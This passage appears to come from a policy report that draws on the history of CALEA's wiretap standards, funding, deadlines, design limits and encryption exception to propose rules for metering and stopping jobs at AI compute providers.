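Workload classification should also wait. The J-Standard covered packet data before anyone had agreed on how to remove the content, and carriers were allowed to deliver everything. If a compute standard included classification too early, providers might similarly send regulators raw sensor readings because nobody had agreed on how to turn them into a reliable label. One carrier told the Inspector General that the FBI should have started with basic requirements, got them approved and added others later, an approach that would suit compute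 providers well.

### Would the companies write themselves an easy standard?

Providers and chip designers know their equipment far better than any regulator does, and a specification that doesn't fit how data centres work is likely to be expensive or useless. The risk is capture, where the companies use the drafting to protect themselves. The rules for metering compute give them an easy way to do this. In the earlier example of 16,000 chips running for 60 days, the total is 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP if the standard assumes 16-bit arithmetic and 30% utilisation, but 1.7 × 10²⁶ if it assumes 8-bit arithmetic and full utilisation. Under a law that required reports above 10²⁶, whether this customer was reported would depend on which assumptions were written into a technical appendix.

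CALEA's history offers mixed evidence on industry-written standards. The FCC eventually required six functions that the industry had left out, which suggests that the industry's draft was too narrow, although the FCC had to redefine several terms to do so. It refused three others because the statute did not require them, so the FBI had asked for too much. The right to petition exposed both problems because police who wanted more surveillance and civil liberties groups who wanted less were both determined to use it.

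The opposing sides in compute oversight may be less evenly matched than they were under CALEA. The cloud companies that would draft the standard are partners of leading AI developers, and Nvidia would gain an advantage over other chip designers if the standard followed its attestation service. Police noticed when a wiretap function was missing because they used wiretaps regularly. No American agency yet depends on compute measurements in that way, so a weak standard could go unchallenged for years.

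Industry drafting still looks like the better starting point, but Congress should not copy section 107 unchanged. CALEA set no deadline for the industry to finish its standard. A compute law could set one, and have an agency's own standard take effect if the companies missed it. It could also apply the cost and privacy tests to the industry's draft, so that even functions the companies had accepted would be reviewed.

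The safe harbor should also cover each function separately. The FCC came close to this in 1999, when it required carriers to provide the undisputed parts of the J-Standard by June 2000 but gave them until September 2001 for packet data and the six punch-list functions. If the rules for compute providers were split in a similar way, a dispute over how to classify workloads would not delay metering.

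## Who pays, and how long providers get

Meeting a standard often means modifying equipment that is already in service. Under Section 109 of CALEA, the government pays for those modifications if the carrier had installed or deployed the equipment by January 1, 1995, about ten weeks after the Act became law. The carrier pays for anything newer.

### The dividing date

For older equipment, the Attorney General may, but does not have to, agree to pay all reasonable costs directly associated with the changes, if Congress has provided the money. If a carrier asks for payment and the Attorney General does not agree, the U.S. Code treats the equipment as compliant until the carrier replaces it, significantly upgrades it or otherwise makes major changes to it. A carrier that asked for payment and did not get it could therefore lawfully run a 1990 switch with no wiretap software until it replaced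 or substantially changed the switch.

For newer equipment, a carrier can avoid the cost only if the FCC finds that compliance is not "reasonably achievable". The FCC has a year to decide whether compliance would impose "significant difficulty or expense" on the carrier or its customers, and it must consider eleven factors. The right-hand column below is based on *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act and Broadband Access and Services* (2006), an order in which the FCC explained how it would apply these factors.

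| Factor | How the FCC would apply it |
|---|---|
| Public safety and national security | More weight than the other factors; evidence includes five years of surveillance requests |
| Rates for basic residential telephone service | Relevant only to certain rate-regulated carriers |
| Privacy of communications police may not intercept | Evidence that the available solutions could not protect it |
| Cost-effective methods | Evidence that every available solution would be too difficult or expensive |
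| Nature and cost of the equipment | A harmful effect on the carrier's facilities |
| Operation of the equipment | A specific harmful effect on operations |
| Encouraging new technologies | A named service the carrier could not launch or would have to withdraw |
| The carrier's financial resources | Balance sheets and all available sources of finance |
| Competition | A specific harm that the carrier can quantify |
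| Design work begun before 1995 | Rarely relevant to broadband or internet telephone services |
| Anything else the FCC thinks appropriate | Decided case by case |

A carrier whose petition succeeds may ask the Attorney General to pay the additional cost. If the Attorney General declines, the equipment counts as compliant until the carrier replaces or substantially upgrades it. The FCC said that the government need only pay for the cheapest workable solution, and that a carrier could not win merely by showing that no industry standard existed. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General reported that the FCC had never granted such a petition by March 2006.

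### Equipment bought before there was a standard

The January 1995 cutoff caused trouble because carriers kept buying switches while the standard was still in dispute. They had to pay to make equipment bought after that date comply with CALEA, but the J-Standard was not published until December 1997. Some wireless companies did not yet exist when CALEA passed.

The FBI said these companies should have built to its own specifications. This was unreasonable for the earliest purchases. Congress's audit agency reported in *Status of CALEA Implementation* (GAO, April 1996) that the FBI had not finalised its requirements. By then, carriers had been buying equipment for 15 months without a settled specification from either side.

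The industry tried to make the government pay for more equipment by disputing the meaning of "installed or deployed". Under rules the FBI issued in March 1997, the government would pay only for equipment that was in a carrier's network by the cut-off date. A bill introduced a year later, the U.S. Congress' *CALEA Implementation Amendments of 1998* (1998), would have defined "deployed" as available anywhere in the industry. The government would then have had to pay to modify a switch that a carrier bought in 1997 if the same model had been on sale in 1994.

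*Wireless Receives Assurances CALEA Compliance Date Will Be Changed*, in RCR Wireless, quotes Justice Department official Stephen Colgate calling the 1995 date the "fundamental agreement" of CALEA. Congress did not adopt the new definition, and a federal district court sided with the government in August 2000.

### Where the $500 million went

Before CALEA passed, the industry estimated that compliance would cost $3 billion to $5 billion, while FBI director Freeh estimated $500 million to $1 billion. Congress authorised $500 million. The Justice Department Inspector General's *Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2004) describes that amount as a compromise between estimates mostly made without engineering analysis.

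The money also came late. The Telecommunications Carrier Compliance Fund received about $103 million in fiscal year 1997, nothing in the next two years, and a combined $397 million in fiscal years 2000 and 2001. Almost 80 percent of it arrived after October 1998, the carriers' original compliance deadline.

The FBI spent most of the fund on licences for wiretap software. It bought them directly from switch manufacturers such as Nortel, Lucent and Siemens, so that every carrier using their switches could have the software free. The manufacturers initially asked for $734 million and settled for about $447 million. The reduction from their opening bid is poor evidence that the final price was fair. The manufacturers refused to give the FBI adequate cost data, and the Inspector General repeatedly declined to say whether the prices were reasonable.

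The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2008) gives the final accounts. The FBI spent $451.7 million on software licences and $7.5 million on deploying, activating and testing the software. Congress took back $40.3 million in 2007, leaving $5,037.

The FBI thus spent 60 times as much buying the software as getting it to work. Its lawyers had warned in 2000 that the licences did not guarantee that the software could be used, and that Congress would have to provide more money to deploy it. In 2005 the FBI agreed to pay Verizon $2.9 million and BellSouth $1.6 million to activate the software on older switches, about $2,500 per switch. Another carrier asked for $170 million, and the FBI broke off negotiations.

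Two landline carriers told the Inspector General that compliance had cost them about $24,000 and $33,000 per switch. Those figures do not prove that the FBI underpaid, since they may cover different work on different equipment, but they show how hard it was for an outsider to judge a fair price.

### What worked after ten years

In 2006 the Inspector General reported FBI estimates that carriers had activated CALEA software on 10 to 20 percent of landline switches, about 50 percent of pre-1995 wireless switches, and 90 percent of newer wireless switches.

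These figures are useful as a warning but unreliable as measurements. The FBI based them on information from carriers that had asked for more time, and it assumed that the rest were compliant. A carrier that had not asked might instead have been betting that it would never receive a wiretap order. States license telephone carriers, and the FCC had no complete list of them.

The same percentages had already appeared in the 2004 audit, so they may have been out of date. In one place, that audit gives the 10 to 20 percent as a share of the landline switches that had the software installed. Only 6,127 of the 14,677 landline switches had it, so on that reading carriers had activated the software on 4 to 8 percent of all landline switches.

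Other evidence suggests a higher figure. Five landline carriers alone reported 2,909 compliant switches to the Inspector General, about 20 percent of the 14,677 counted two years earlier. Most landline switches probably still lacked working software, but nobody could say how many.

A survey the FBI began in late 2005 found a different problem. On many switches, carriers had working wiretap software but had not trained their staff to use it or had not made it available to police. According to the Inspector General, 258 carriers reported on 3,858 switches, and 1,530 of these could not produce a CALEA-compliant wiretap. Untrained staff or lack of police access accounted for 1,210 of the 1,530. Carriers had not installed the software on another 169 and had not activated it on the remaining 151.

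The landline delay probably harmed investigations less than one would expect from the percentages. In 2004, 88 percent of authorised wiretaps were on portable devices, mostly served by the wireless networks where CALEA had made more progress. The FBI gave the Inspector General 57 examples of recent wiretaps, and none involved a problem on a landline. Where the software worked, police could often start receiving information within a day, whereas previously it could take several weeks.

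### Deadlines that kept moving

CALEA let the FCC extend a carrier's deadline by up to two years if the carrier could not comply using available technology, and it did not limit the number of extensions. In September 1998 the FCC moved the deadline for newer equipment to June 2000 because no manufacturer yet had a product that met the J-Standard. Three more rounds of extensions followed.

| New deadline | Carriers that applied | Switches covered |
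|---|---|---|
| June 30, 2002 | About 1,400 | 10,784 |
| June 30, 2004 | 607 | 7,317 |
| June 30, 2006 | About 400 | 1,287 |

The FBI had encouraged these extensions. Under its "flexible deployment" programme, it supported a carrier's request if the carrier supplied a schedule and did not delay work in areas where police used many wiretaps. The carrier could then save money by installing the software during its normal upgrades. Once a carrier applied, the FCC treated it as having a provisional extension.

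The drop from 1,400 carriers to 400 does not prove that 1,000 finished the required work. The last 400 may include carriers that were not among the original 1,400. Some carriers may also have stopped applying because they had only pre-1995 equipment, which the law treated as compliant while the carriers waited for payment.

In 2006, the FCC decided that it could grant extensions only for equipment deployed before October 25, 1998, which excluded most internet services. It gave broadband and internet telephone providers until May 2007 to comply and required them to report on their progress.

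### The fight over capacity

CALEA had separate payment rules for capacity, meaning the number of wiretaps a carrier could run at once. In *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Bureau of Investigation* (Williams, 2002), the D.C. Circuit held that the government had to pay only for the upgrades it had agreed to fund after a carrier reported a shortage. If a carrier later expanded its network at its own expense, police could use the added capacity without paying for it.

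The telephone companies objected that this gave them a reason to build too little. A carrier that added spare wiretap capacity would pay for it, but one that waited for the FBI's next notice might be reimbursed. The court acknowledged the incentive but found the statute clear.

The companies had more success challenging the capacity requirements themselves. The court struck down the FBI's rule giving carriers five business days to expand from the expected number of wiretaps to the maximum. The FBI had based that deadline on how long it usually took to arrange an individual wiretap, which is a much smaller task than ordering, installing and testing new hardware.

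It also told the FBI to explain two of its counting methods. The FBI had treated all types of surveillance alike, although intercepting the content of a call could require up to five delivery channels and a pen register typically needed one. It had also counted interceptions as simultaneous if they happened on the same day, even if they never overlapped. The FBI responded in *Implementation of Section 104 of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2003), more than five years after its original notice.

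A compute law could easily repeat this mistake. Requiring providers to be able to stop ten jobs at once means little unless the law also specifies the size of those jobs, because one job might use eight accelerators and another 16,000.

### Why it took so long

The long dispute over standards explains the early delay well, since manufacturers could not finish the software while the FCC and the courts were still deciding what it had to do. The Inspector General called that dispute the main cause in 2006, but in 2004 had put more of the blame on carriers, saying they had stalled by challenging the standards and the FBI's payment rules. Some of those challenges were justified, since the carriers won important parts of both their appeals in the D.C. Circuit.

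The five landline carriers reported that all 1,285 of their newer switches were compliant, but only 1,624 of their 4,135 older ones, or 39 percent. One carrier had equipped none of its 1,900 older switches. Carriers that had not equipped their older switches said they were waiting for the FBI to pay for activation. The dispute over standards cannot explain the gap between newer and older switches.

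This comparison is probably the best evidence on the effect of money, because the companies and the dispute over standards were the same. But it relies on the carriers' own reports, and older switches may have been harder to upgrade. Still, one carrier had equipped all 634 of its older switches, so age alone did not make the work impossible.

Weak reporting made the delay harder to notice and correct. CALEA did not require carriers to tell anyone whether their switches complied. The FBI never sued a carrier. It told the Inspector General that this was because the law treated older equipment as compliant until the government paid, and extensions covered the newer equipment. An industry representative argued that the lack of lawsuits showed that no carrier's failure had deprived police of important evidence. Police officials replied that they did not seek a wiretap order when they knew the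 carrier could not carry it out. Nobody counted how often this happened, so the dispute could not be settled.

Most likely, the standards fight caused most of the delay until 2002, and waiting for payment then kept much of the older landline equipment out of use. With better reporting, Congress would have learned much sooner that the licences it had funded were not being used, though this would not have fixed either problem.

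### What the same rule would mean for accelerators

The following figures are invented to show how the rule would work. Suppose a compute provider owns 100,000 accelerators that cost $30,000 each, for a total of $3 billion. If retrofitting them with an oversight function costs 1 percent of the hardware price, the bill is:

100,000 × $30,000 × 0.01 = $30 million

That is $300 per accelerator. If the provider rents them out at $2 an hour, it would earn this back in 150 hours, or a little over six days. But the work might also require shutting machines down. The provider would lose $4.8 million in rent for each day the whole fleet was off, so six days of downtime would nearly double the cost.

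Suppose half of the accelerators were in service before the cut-off date. Under CALEA's formula, the government would owe $15 million for those. If it did not pay, the provider could lawfully keep running 50,000 accelerators without the function, about three times as many as Meta used to train Llama 3 405B. Exempting old equipment is riskier for compute than it was for telephones, because a developer could gather exempt accelerators in one place and train a large model on them, whereas an old telephone switch served one area.

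The 1 percent is the least certain number in the example, and it would vary greatly by function. Metering from billing records might cost far less, because providers already have the data. A tamper-resistant limit built into the chip could not be added to most existing accelerators, so the provider would have to replace them, and the cost would be closer to the full $3 billion.

### Does fast turnover favour a rule for new equipment only?

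A rule that covers only new equipment works well if companies replace or expand their equipment quickly. Wireless companies did this much faster than landline companies. In the FBI's 2004 figures, 80 percent of landline switches dated from before 1995, compared with 15 percent of wireless switches. Nine years after the cut-off date, the duty to comply without public money therefore covered most wireless equipment but not most landline equipment.

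Accelerators are probably more like the wireless switches, since AI companies are building quickly and want the newest chips. If the provider in the example replaced a fifth of its fleet each year, a rule for new equipment would cover 60 percent after three years and all of it after five. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* similarly allows four years for enough new chips to reach data centres.

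Providers could rush to buy exempt chips before the deadline, sell old ones to buyers who want to avoid oversight, or put off upgrades that would end the exemption. Under CALEA, older equipment lost its protection after a "significant" upgrade, but in October 2001 the FBI was still proposing definitions of that term. For accelerators, it would be unclear whether a firmware update counted. A fixed expiry date for the exemption, perhaps five years after the rule takes effect, would be clearer and would limit the value of stockpiling.

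Congress should also treat functions in the chip differently from those in the provider's systems. Keeping identity records, metering usage from bills and suspending accounts do not depend on new hardware, so a law could require these abilities for the whole fleet within a year or so. It could require functions built into the chip only for new chip models. Both deadlines should run from the publication of a usable standard, so that providers do not have to guess what to buy, as the wireless companies did.

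### Who should pay

Providers should probably pay for oversight functions in new equipment. A cost of $300 on a $30,000 accelerator is manageable, and designing a function in from the start is usually cheaper than adding it later. Providers could pass the cost on to their customers, as the FCC allowed many telephone companies to do.

Advocates of public funding usually argue that oversight benefits everyone and that an agency spending its own budget will ask for less. CALEA only weakly supports the second argument, since the FBI paid about $452 million for licences without seeing the manufacturers' costs. Public funding also created the stalemate over older equipment, because carriers could lawfully do nothing until they were paid.

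Paying to retrofit a few important sites that hold many existing accelerators is easier to justify. The government could choose the sites, offer a set price per accelerator and require the manufacturer to show the government its accounts before being paid. If a modification also helped the provider's own business, the government could pay only the extra cost of the oversight function, as CALEA's rules already provide.

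Some costs do not shrink with the size of the company, which is the case for exempting or subsidising small providers. One internet telephone provider told the Inspector General that it was paying a contractor about $100,000 to develop its wiretap system, plus $14,000 to $15,000 a month. That comes to at least $268,000 in the first year, before any fees for actual wiretaps.

A levy on all customers would be clumsier. In 2006, the FCC rejected a national surcharge for CALEA because it would add paperwork and give carriers little reason to keep their costs down.

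The government would still have to pay for using the system. Police told the Inspector General that a traditional wiretap cost about $250 and one with CALEA features about $2,200. Of 82 agencies, 31 said carriers' fees limited how many wiretaps they carried out. The FCC ruled in 2006 that carriers could charge for carrying out a wiretap but could not use those fees to recover the cost of building the capability. A compute law should make the same distinction, with fees published in advance, or a regulator may be unable to afford to use what providers have built.

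Any public payment should also depend on a successful test. The FBI paid Verizon and BellSouth after they certified that their switches worked, but it did not test the switches itself. A regulator could instead pay a compute provider only after it has measured or stopped a trial job at the regulator's request.

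## Limits on design mandates and the encryption exception

A regulator that tests a function will be tempted to tell the provider how to build it. Section 103(b)(1) of CALEA gives no law enforcement agency authority to "require any specific design of equipment, facilities, services, features, or system configurations", or to prohibit a company from adopting one. The protection covers equipment manufacturers and all providers of electronic communications, not only the carriers that have to build wiretap capabilities.

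Early versions of the bill would have barred companies from introducing any service that police could not tap. The House Judiciary Committee called the final version "the exact opposite". If a carrier cannot reasonably make a new service comply, it can launch the service anyway, and a court can block the service only after making the two findings in section 108. Each carrier decides how to comply, and it need not make every part of its network tappable as long as police can intercept each communication somewhere.

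A carrier's design choices also affect how much the law requires of it. If a forwarded call passes through the carrier's own system, the carrier must be able to isolate it. If the network sends the call straight to another company, the carrier only has to identify that company. The committee also said that a carrier need not modify its system to obtain call-identifying information that is not reasonably available. Compute providers with the same freedom could design their systems to record less. For example, a provider that charged a flat monthly fee might stop recording chip-hours. A compute law would therefore need to list the records that every provider must be able to produce.

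### When a required function becomes a required design

Section 103(b)(1) restricts law enforcement agencies but not the FCC, which could set technical requirements when someone challenged the industry's standard. For most of the punch-list functions it ordered, the FCC specified a message police should receive, such as notice that someone has joined a conference call, and left the engineering to manufacturers. Its requirement for a switch to turn digit extraction on and off came closer to mandating a design.

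If Congress copied the clause word for word, it might not bind a civilian regulator such as the Commerce Department. A better version would name whichever agency will use the compute functions and let a separate body settle disputes over standards.

A requirement is more likely to specify a function than a design if providers with differently built systems could all meet it, and if an inspector could check the result without examining how the provider achieved it.

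Metering passes both tests. A law could require a provider to report any customer's accelerator-hours within a day and convert them to operations using a stated peak rate. This would specify the calculation but let the provider choose its own billing software. Requiring the provider to read a particular counter on Nvidia's chips would be a design mandate, and it wouldn't work for a provider that rented out another company's chips.

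A requirement to stop a job is harder to classify, because a performance requirement can become a design requirement if it is strict enough to leave only one way to comply. Providers could meet a one-hour deadline in several ways, from taking back the machines to cutting the power. But if the law demanded a stop within one second of a signed command from the regulator, with no action by the provider's staff, every provider would in practice have to install an automatic remote switch, even though the law didn't mention any component.

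The third example is a duty to be able to tell a regulator what data any customer is training on. A provider might be able to do this on conventional machines, but not with confidential computing, which encrypts data so that the machine's operator cannot read it. The provider could comply only by not offering confidential computing, so the duty would amount to a ban on a feature, which section 103(b)(1) also stops police from imposing.

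### Who holds the key

Under section 103(b)(3) of CALEA, a carrier is not responsible for decrypting a customer's communication, or for ensuring that the government can decrypt it, unless the carrier both provided the encryption and has the information needed to undo it.

If a customer encrypts a call with software bought elsewhere and keeps the key, the carrier must still isolate the call and deliver it to the government, but the government is responsible for decrypting it.

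If a carrier sells an encrypted calling service and keeps the keys, it must be able to give police a readable version of the calls.

If the carrier supplies the encryption but designs it so that only the callers' devices have the keys, it has no duty to decrypt. The House Judiciary Committee confirmed that carriers could deploy encryption they were unable to decrypt. This is the most important of the three situations because a carrier can avoid the duty by choosing not to keep a key.

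The exception covers the content of communications. Hurwitz (2017), in *EncryptionCongress Mod (Apple + CALEA)*, points out that it does not mention encrypted call-identifying information, although the statute usually refers to the two together elsewhere. Hurwitz thinks this may indicate that Congress today would protect encrypted content but keep information about the communication available. The same distinction would work well in requirements for compute providers.

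The encryption exception postponed the question of decryption and should not be read as a carefully negotiated settlement. According to Hurwitz, early drafts of CALEA also covered decryption, but Congress and the FBI separated the issues after opposition to the bill. The government expected its own encryption system, which included the Clipper chip, to meet the immediate need, and planned to return to Congress later. Still, the committee wrote that the provision "protects the right to use encryption" and that it did not intend CALEA as a step towards any limit on encryption.

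### The FBI's attempts to narrow the exception

By 2010 more people were communicating through internet services that CALEA did not cover. Savage (2010) reported in *U.S. Is Working to Ease Wiretaps on the Internet* that officials wanted Congress to require all communications services to be able to carry out wiretap orders. Services that encrypted messages would need a way to unscramble them. Foreign providers doing business in the United States would need an American office that could perform intercepts, and developers of peer-to-peer software, which connects users directly, would have to redesign it.

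Officials said companies could choose their own methods, but this conceded little to makers of peer-to-peer software, which was designed to have no central point. James Dempsey of the Center for Democracy and Technology said officials wanted internet services to "function the way that the telephone system used to function".

The FBI's general counsel, Valerie Caproni, argued that the plan preserved existing authority without expanding it. Building a capability after an order arrived could delay a wiretap for months, and the FBI had spent $9.75 million in the previous year helping companies build such capabilities. Officials also said that a capability designed in from the start was less likely to create security holes than one added in a hurry, and that the provider, not the government, would hold the key. This addresses the fear of a government store of keys, but thieves would also target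 a store held by a provider.

Savage noted that there were no public figures on how often a service's design had frustrated a court order. Officials' evidence was mostly anecdotal, and much of it did not concern encryption. In *Going Dark*, Caproni (2011) told Congress about an arms trafficker who deliberately used services without intercept capabilities, and a child prostitution case in which agents did not seek a wiretap because a social network could not carry one out. Caproni blamed the lack of a way to intercept in both cases, which is a good argument for extending CALEA to more services but has little bearing on whether they should keep encryption keys. Caproni also testified that solving the problem did not require "fundamental changes in encryption technology", and that the hardest targets would need individually tailored solutions.

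By 2013 the FBI had dropped the demand for keys. NDTV's *FBI pushes for easier monitoring on Internet*, a syndicated New York Times story, describes a revised plan that relied on fines, starting at $25,000 a day, for companies that failed to carry out wiretap orders. A company would face the strictest deadlines and fines only after it had received its first order or a warning from the Attorney General and then had 30 days to consult the government about technical problems. Small start-ups could therefore mostly ignore the issue. Services that fully encrypted messages between users could keep operating.

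Twenty computer scientists argued in Princeton CITP's *CALEA II* that redesigning secure communication tools for wiretapping would endanger users and make American companies less competitive. Albert Gidari, a lawyer for technology companies, warned that foreign governments looking for dissidents would copy the proposed fines. Neither plan became law, and in October 2015 the FBI's director told the Senate that the administration was not seeking legislation.

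### The 2016 iPhone dispute

Meanwhile, the government was asking courts for help with locked phones. By early 2016, Apple had helped the government get past the passcodes of at least 70 devices but was contesting about a dozen newer requests. The San Bernardino order was unusually demanding because it required Apple to write and sign new software. The court issued the order on February 16, 2016, and vacated it on March 29, according to the docket at the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

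During those six weeks, a magistrate judge in New York ruled on a similar request in *In re Order Requiring Apple, Inc.* The phone belonged to a man who had pleaded guilty to a drug conspiracy. Both sides agreed that CALEA did not oblige Apple to help (Orenstein, 2016). The government argued that CALEA covered data moving through a network, not data stored on a phone, so the court could use the All Writs Act. Apple argued that Congress had decided in CALEA which companies must help, and had left companies like Apple out.

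Judge Orenstein sided with Apple. He thought it was a "close call" whether CALEA and related statutes implied a prohibition, but he held that the All Writs Act could not supply a power that Congress had considered and declined to grant. The government had filed its request on the same day the FBI's director told the Senate that the administration would not seek legislation.

Hurwitz calls Apple's reading of CALEA "unequivocally wrong", because the statute sets duties for carriers and does not regulate devices that people own. That is probably the better reading of the encryption exception. But Orenstein relied more on the wider set of statutes and on the limits of the All Writs Act, and those arguments do not depend on section 103(b)(3). A magistrate judge's ruling does not bind other courts, and the San Bernardino case ended without a decision, so the dispute did not settle how far CALEA's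 exceptions limit other kinds of court order.

### A draft exception for compute

Confidential computing most resembles the carrier that supplies encryption without keeping a key, because the cloud company rents out a machine it cannot read. In plain words, an equivalent exception might be:

1. A compute provider need not decrypt or inspect a customer's protected code, data or model, or ensure that the government can, unless the provider supplied the protection and holds the key.
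2. Providers may offer protection that they cannot open, and chip designers may build it.
3. A provider must still be able to identify the customer, report the number of chips and when and where they ran, and stop the work.
4. No agency or court may use a general power to make a provider or chip designer defeat the protection.

The fourth clause needs to include chip designers because CALEA's encryption exception mentions only carriers. A chip designer that signs the firmware its chips accept is in much the same position as Apple was in 2016. A court might order it to sign a version that exposed the customer's data, even if the cloud company was exempt. Congress could reject the clause and leave such orders to judges, but it should do so explicitly rather than by leaving the statute silent.

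The exception would not require providers to inspect unprotected work. If the rest of the law required only measurements that providers can take without reading customers' data, the exception would mainly protect against later attempts to require more.

### What providers could still report

| Question | Can the provider answer without looking inside? |
|---|---|
| Who is the customer? | Yes, from account and ownership records, if the customer has not hidden behind a shell company |
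| How much computing? | Yes, as chip-hours and an upper bound on operations |
| When did the work run? | Yes, from the records of when machines were assigned |
| Where did it run? | Yes, because the provider knows where its own machines are |
| Was it training or inference? | Sometimes, from power use and network traffic |
| What code, data or model did it involve? | No |
| What was it for? | Only what the customer declares |
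| What can the finished model do? | No, someone would have to test the model |

Suppose two customers each rent 16,000 accelerators for 60 days on protected machines. One trains a weather model, and the other trains a model on the genetics of dangerous viruses. The provider's records of chips, hours and location could be identical. A regulator could use the customers' names and the amount of compute they rented to decide whom to question, but couldn't tell from this information which model is dangerous.

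### Whether the exception is worth its cost

A trained model can be worth a great deal to a competitor, and many cloud companies develop their own AI or are partners of companies that do. A developer therefore has good reason to avoid a provider that must be able to read its work. Foreign customers might also leave American providers if they thought the American government could use that ability. The inspection system would also create a security risk, because anyone who broke into it could steal the models of every customer it covered. Preventing such thefts is one of the jobs Heim and colleagues want providers to do.

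The best argument against the exception is that it may protect the very work a regulator needs to examine. Caproni's arms trafficker sought out services that police could not tap, and a developer with something to hide could likewise choose confidential computing. The exempt share of work could also grow. Hurwitz observes that both sides could accept the 1990s compromise partly because most people rarely used encryption, and that this changed once companies such as Apple built strong encryption into their products. If confidential computing became the default for AI, the exception would go from covering a minority of jobs to covering nearly all of them.

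But the loss is less serious for a compute regulator than for the police. A wiretap has to be secret, so police cannot ask the suspect for a readable copy. A regulator can usually question the developer openly, test the model or ask for a signed attestation about what the machines ran. These methods would not work against a developer that lied about its identity or was beyond the reach of American courts, but the provider could still stop a job it could not read.

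As a compromise for communications, Hurwitz suggests that mass-market services above a certain size either forgo strong end-to-end encryption or keep the ability to disclose content. Applied to compute, this rule would remove encryption's protection from the largest training runs, which produce the models most worth stealing. A better rule would keep the exception for providers of every size and put the duty to disclose on developers. A developer that used more than a set amount of computing would have to let an inspector examine its training data and test its model. Providers' figures on computing use would show which developers had exceeded the threshold.

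## Having the capability and having the authority to use it

A provider that can stop a job still needs to know when it must do so and whose orders to obey. For wiretaps, CALEA leaves both questions to other laws. The House Judiciary Committee intended the four functions in section 103 to be "both a floor and a ceiling", and it recorded FBI director Freeh's testimony that police would get "no more and no less access to information" than before.

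Another part of the Act made some records harder for investigators to get. Before 1994, they could get a log of a person's online activity with an administrative subpoena, which no judge had to approve. CALEA required a court order instead, a change Freeh supported. To get the order, the government must offer "specific and articulable facts" showing that the records matter to a criminal investigation.

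### The employee at the switch

Section 105, as codified in the U.S. Code, requires a carrier to ensure that an interception inside its switching premises can start only with a court order or "other lawful authorization", and only with the "affirmative intervention" of one of the carrier's own officers or employees. The House committee's draft required the employee's involvement, and the final text added the carrier's responsibility for ensuring that the interception is authorised.

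The committee explained that police may not switch on a wiretap remotely. Even in an emergency, they may not enter a switching office to start one without the carrier's knowledge and consent. The rule applies only to the switching premises, so agents can still attach a tap to the wires outside.

This means someone outside the government sees each order and can refuse a plainly defective one. But the employee checks only that an order exists, not whether the judge was right to grant it. "Other lawful authorization" also covers surveillance that no judge has approved in advance, such as some emergency wiretaps. An employee's involvement doesn't keep out hackers either. In 2025 the FCC adopted and then withdrew a reading of section 105 that required carriers to secure their networks against them.

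### Four combinations

| Capability | Authority | Example from communications | Example from AI compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A carrier taps a suspect's calls under a warrant | A cloud company gives a grand jury the billing records of a customer suspected of fraud |
| No | Yes | Police have a warrant but cannot decipher the suspect's messages | A judge grants a warrant for training data that confidential computing hides from the provider |
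| Yes | No | An official searches a database of intercepted messages without meeting the legal standard | A provider could pause a training run that a regulator thinks is dangerous, but no law lets the regulator order it |
| No | No | Police want recordings of every call made in a city last month | A regulator with no evidence of a crime wants to read data that the provider cannot decrypt |

CALEA was meant to fix the situation in which investigators have the authority to intercept communications but lack the capability, which is still common. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025* lists 525 wiretaps in which investigators encountered encryption, and in 486 of them (93 percent) they could not decipher the messages. Some of those 486 may still have produced useful unencrypted material. Law enforcement officials call the strongest form of encryption "warrant-proof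 encryption", according to the Congressional Research Service (2024).

The third situation is the one that worries civil liberties groups. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) let agencies go to American companies to collect the communications of foreigners abroad. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025), a special court approved the programme for up to a year at a time but did not approve each target. The collected data includes Americans' messages to and from those targets, and the FBI can search it.

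Between 2020 and early 2022, FBI staff ran more than 278,000 searches that did not meet the legal standards, according to the encyclopedia article *FBI Section 702 query violations*. They searched for protesters, journalists, campaign donors and members of Congress, among others. The FBI could run these searches itself, without first showing an order to an outside employee, a step that section 105 requires for a wiretap at a telephone switch.

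### Did CALEA lead to more wiretaps?

One objection to separating capability from authority is that the separation may not last. If surveillance becomes easy, police may use it more often, and lawmakers may be tempted to expand police powers to use it. Wiretap statistics offer a partial test. The figures below come from EPIC's *Title III Wiretap Orders*, the 2025 report, and two official tables (the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Authorized Intercepts Granted Pursuant to 18 U.S.C. 2519* and its successor for 2004 to 2014).

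| Year | Wiretaps authorised | Average reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 801 | – |
| 1994 | 1,154 | $49,478 |
| 2004 | 1,710 | $63,011 |
| 2014 | 3,554 | $39,485 |
| 2025 | 1,735 | $92,963 |

The number of wiretaps rose 44 percent in the decade before CALEA and 48 percent in the decade after, so there was no obvious jump when it passed. But this comparison is a weak test, because many carriers had no working CALEA software until after 2000. In the more informative decade from 2004 to 2014, the number of wiretaps doubled and their average cost fell by more than a third. After that, the number fell and the average cost rose.

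That looks like evidence that cheaper wiretaps lead to more wiretapping, but CALEA probably had little to do with the price. Carriers charged about $2,200 for a CALEA wiretap, less than 4 percent of the average cost of a wiretap in 2004. The reported costs also include monitoring the calls, which takes staff time whatever equipment the carrier uses.

Drug investigations explain the rise better, since they accounted for 2,298 of the 2,400 additional wiretaps between 1994 and 2014. They also help explain the latest drop. The Drug Enforcement Administration reported 741 fewer wiretaps in 2025 than in 2024, more than the national decline of 562, and said it had cleared a backlog in 2024. Carriers did not lose the ability to wiretap during that time, so the number of wiretaps seems to depend heavily on what agencies choose to investigate.

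CALEA may still have made some of the growth in wiretaps possible. Portable devices accounted for 96 percent of wiretaps in 2014, and police could not have tapped so many mobile phones without enough ports. Nobody knows how many wiretaps there would have been without the law.

The statistics also have gaps. For example, late reports raised the 2013 total from 3,576 to 4,335. More importantly, the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts notes that officials do not have to report wiretaps that one party consented to, or pen registers used on their own. Convenience would probably increase the use of pen registers most, because orders for them are so easy to get.

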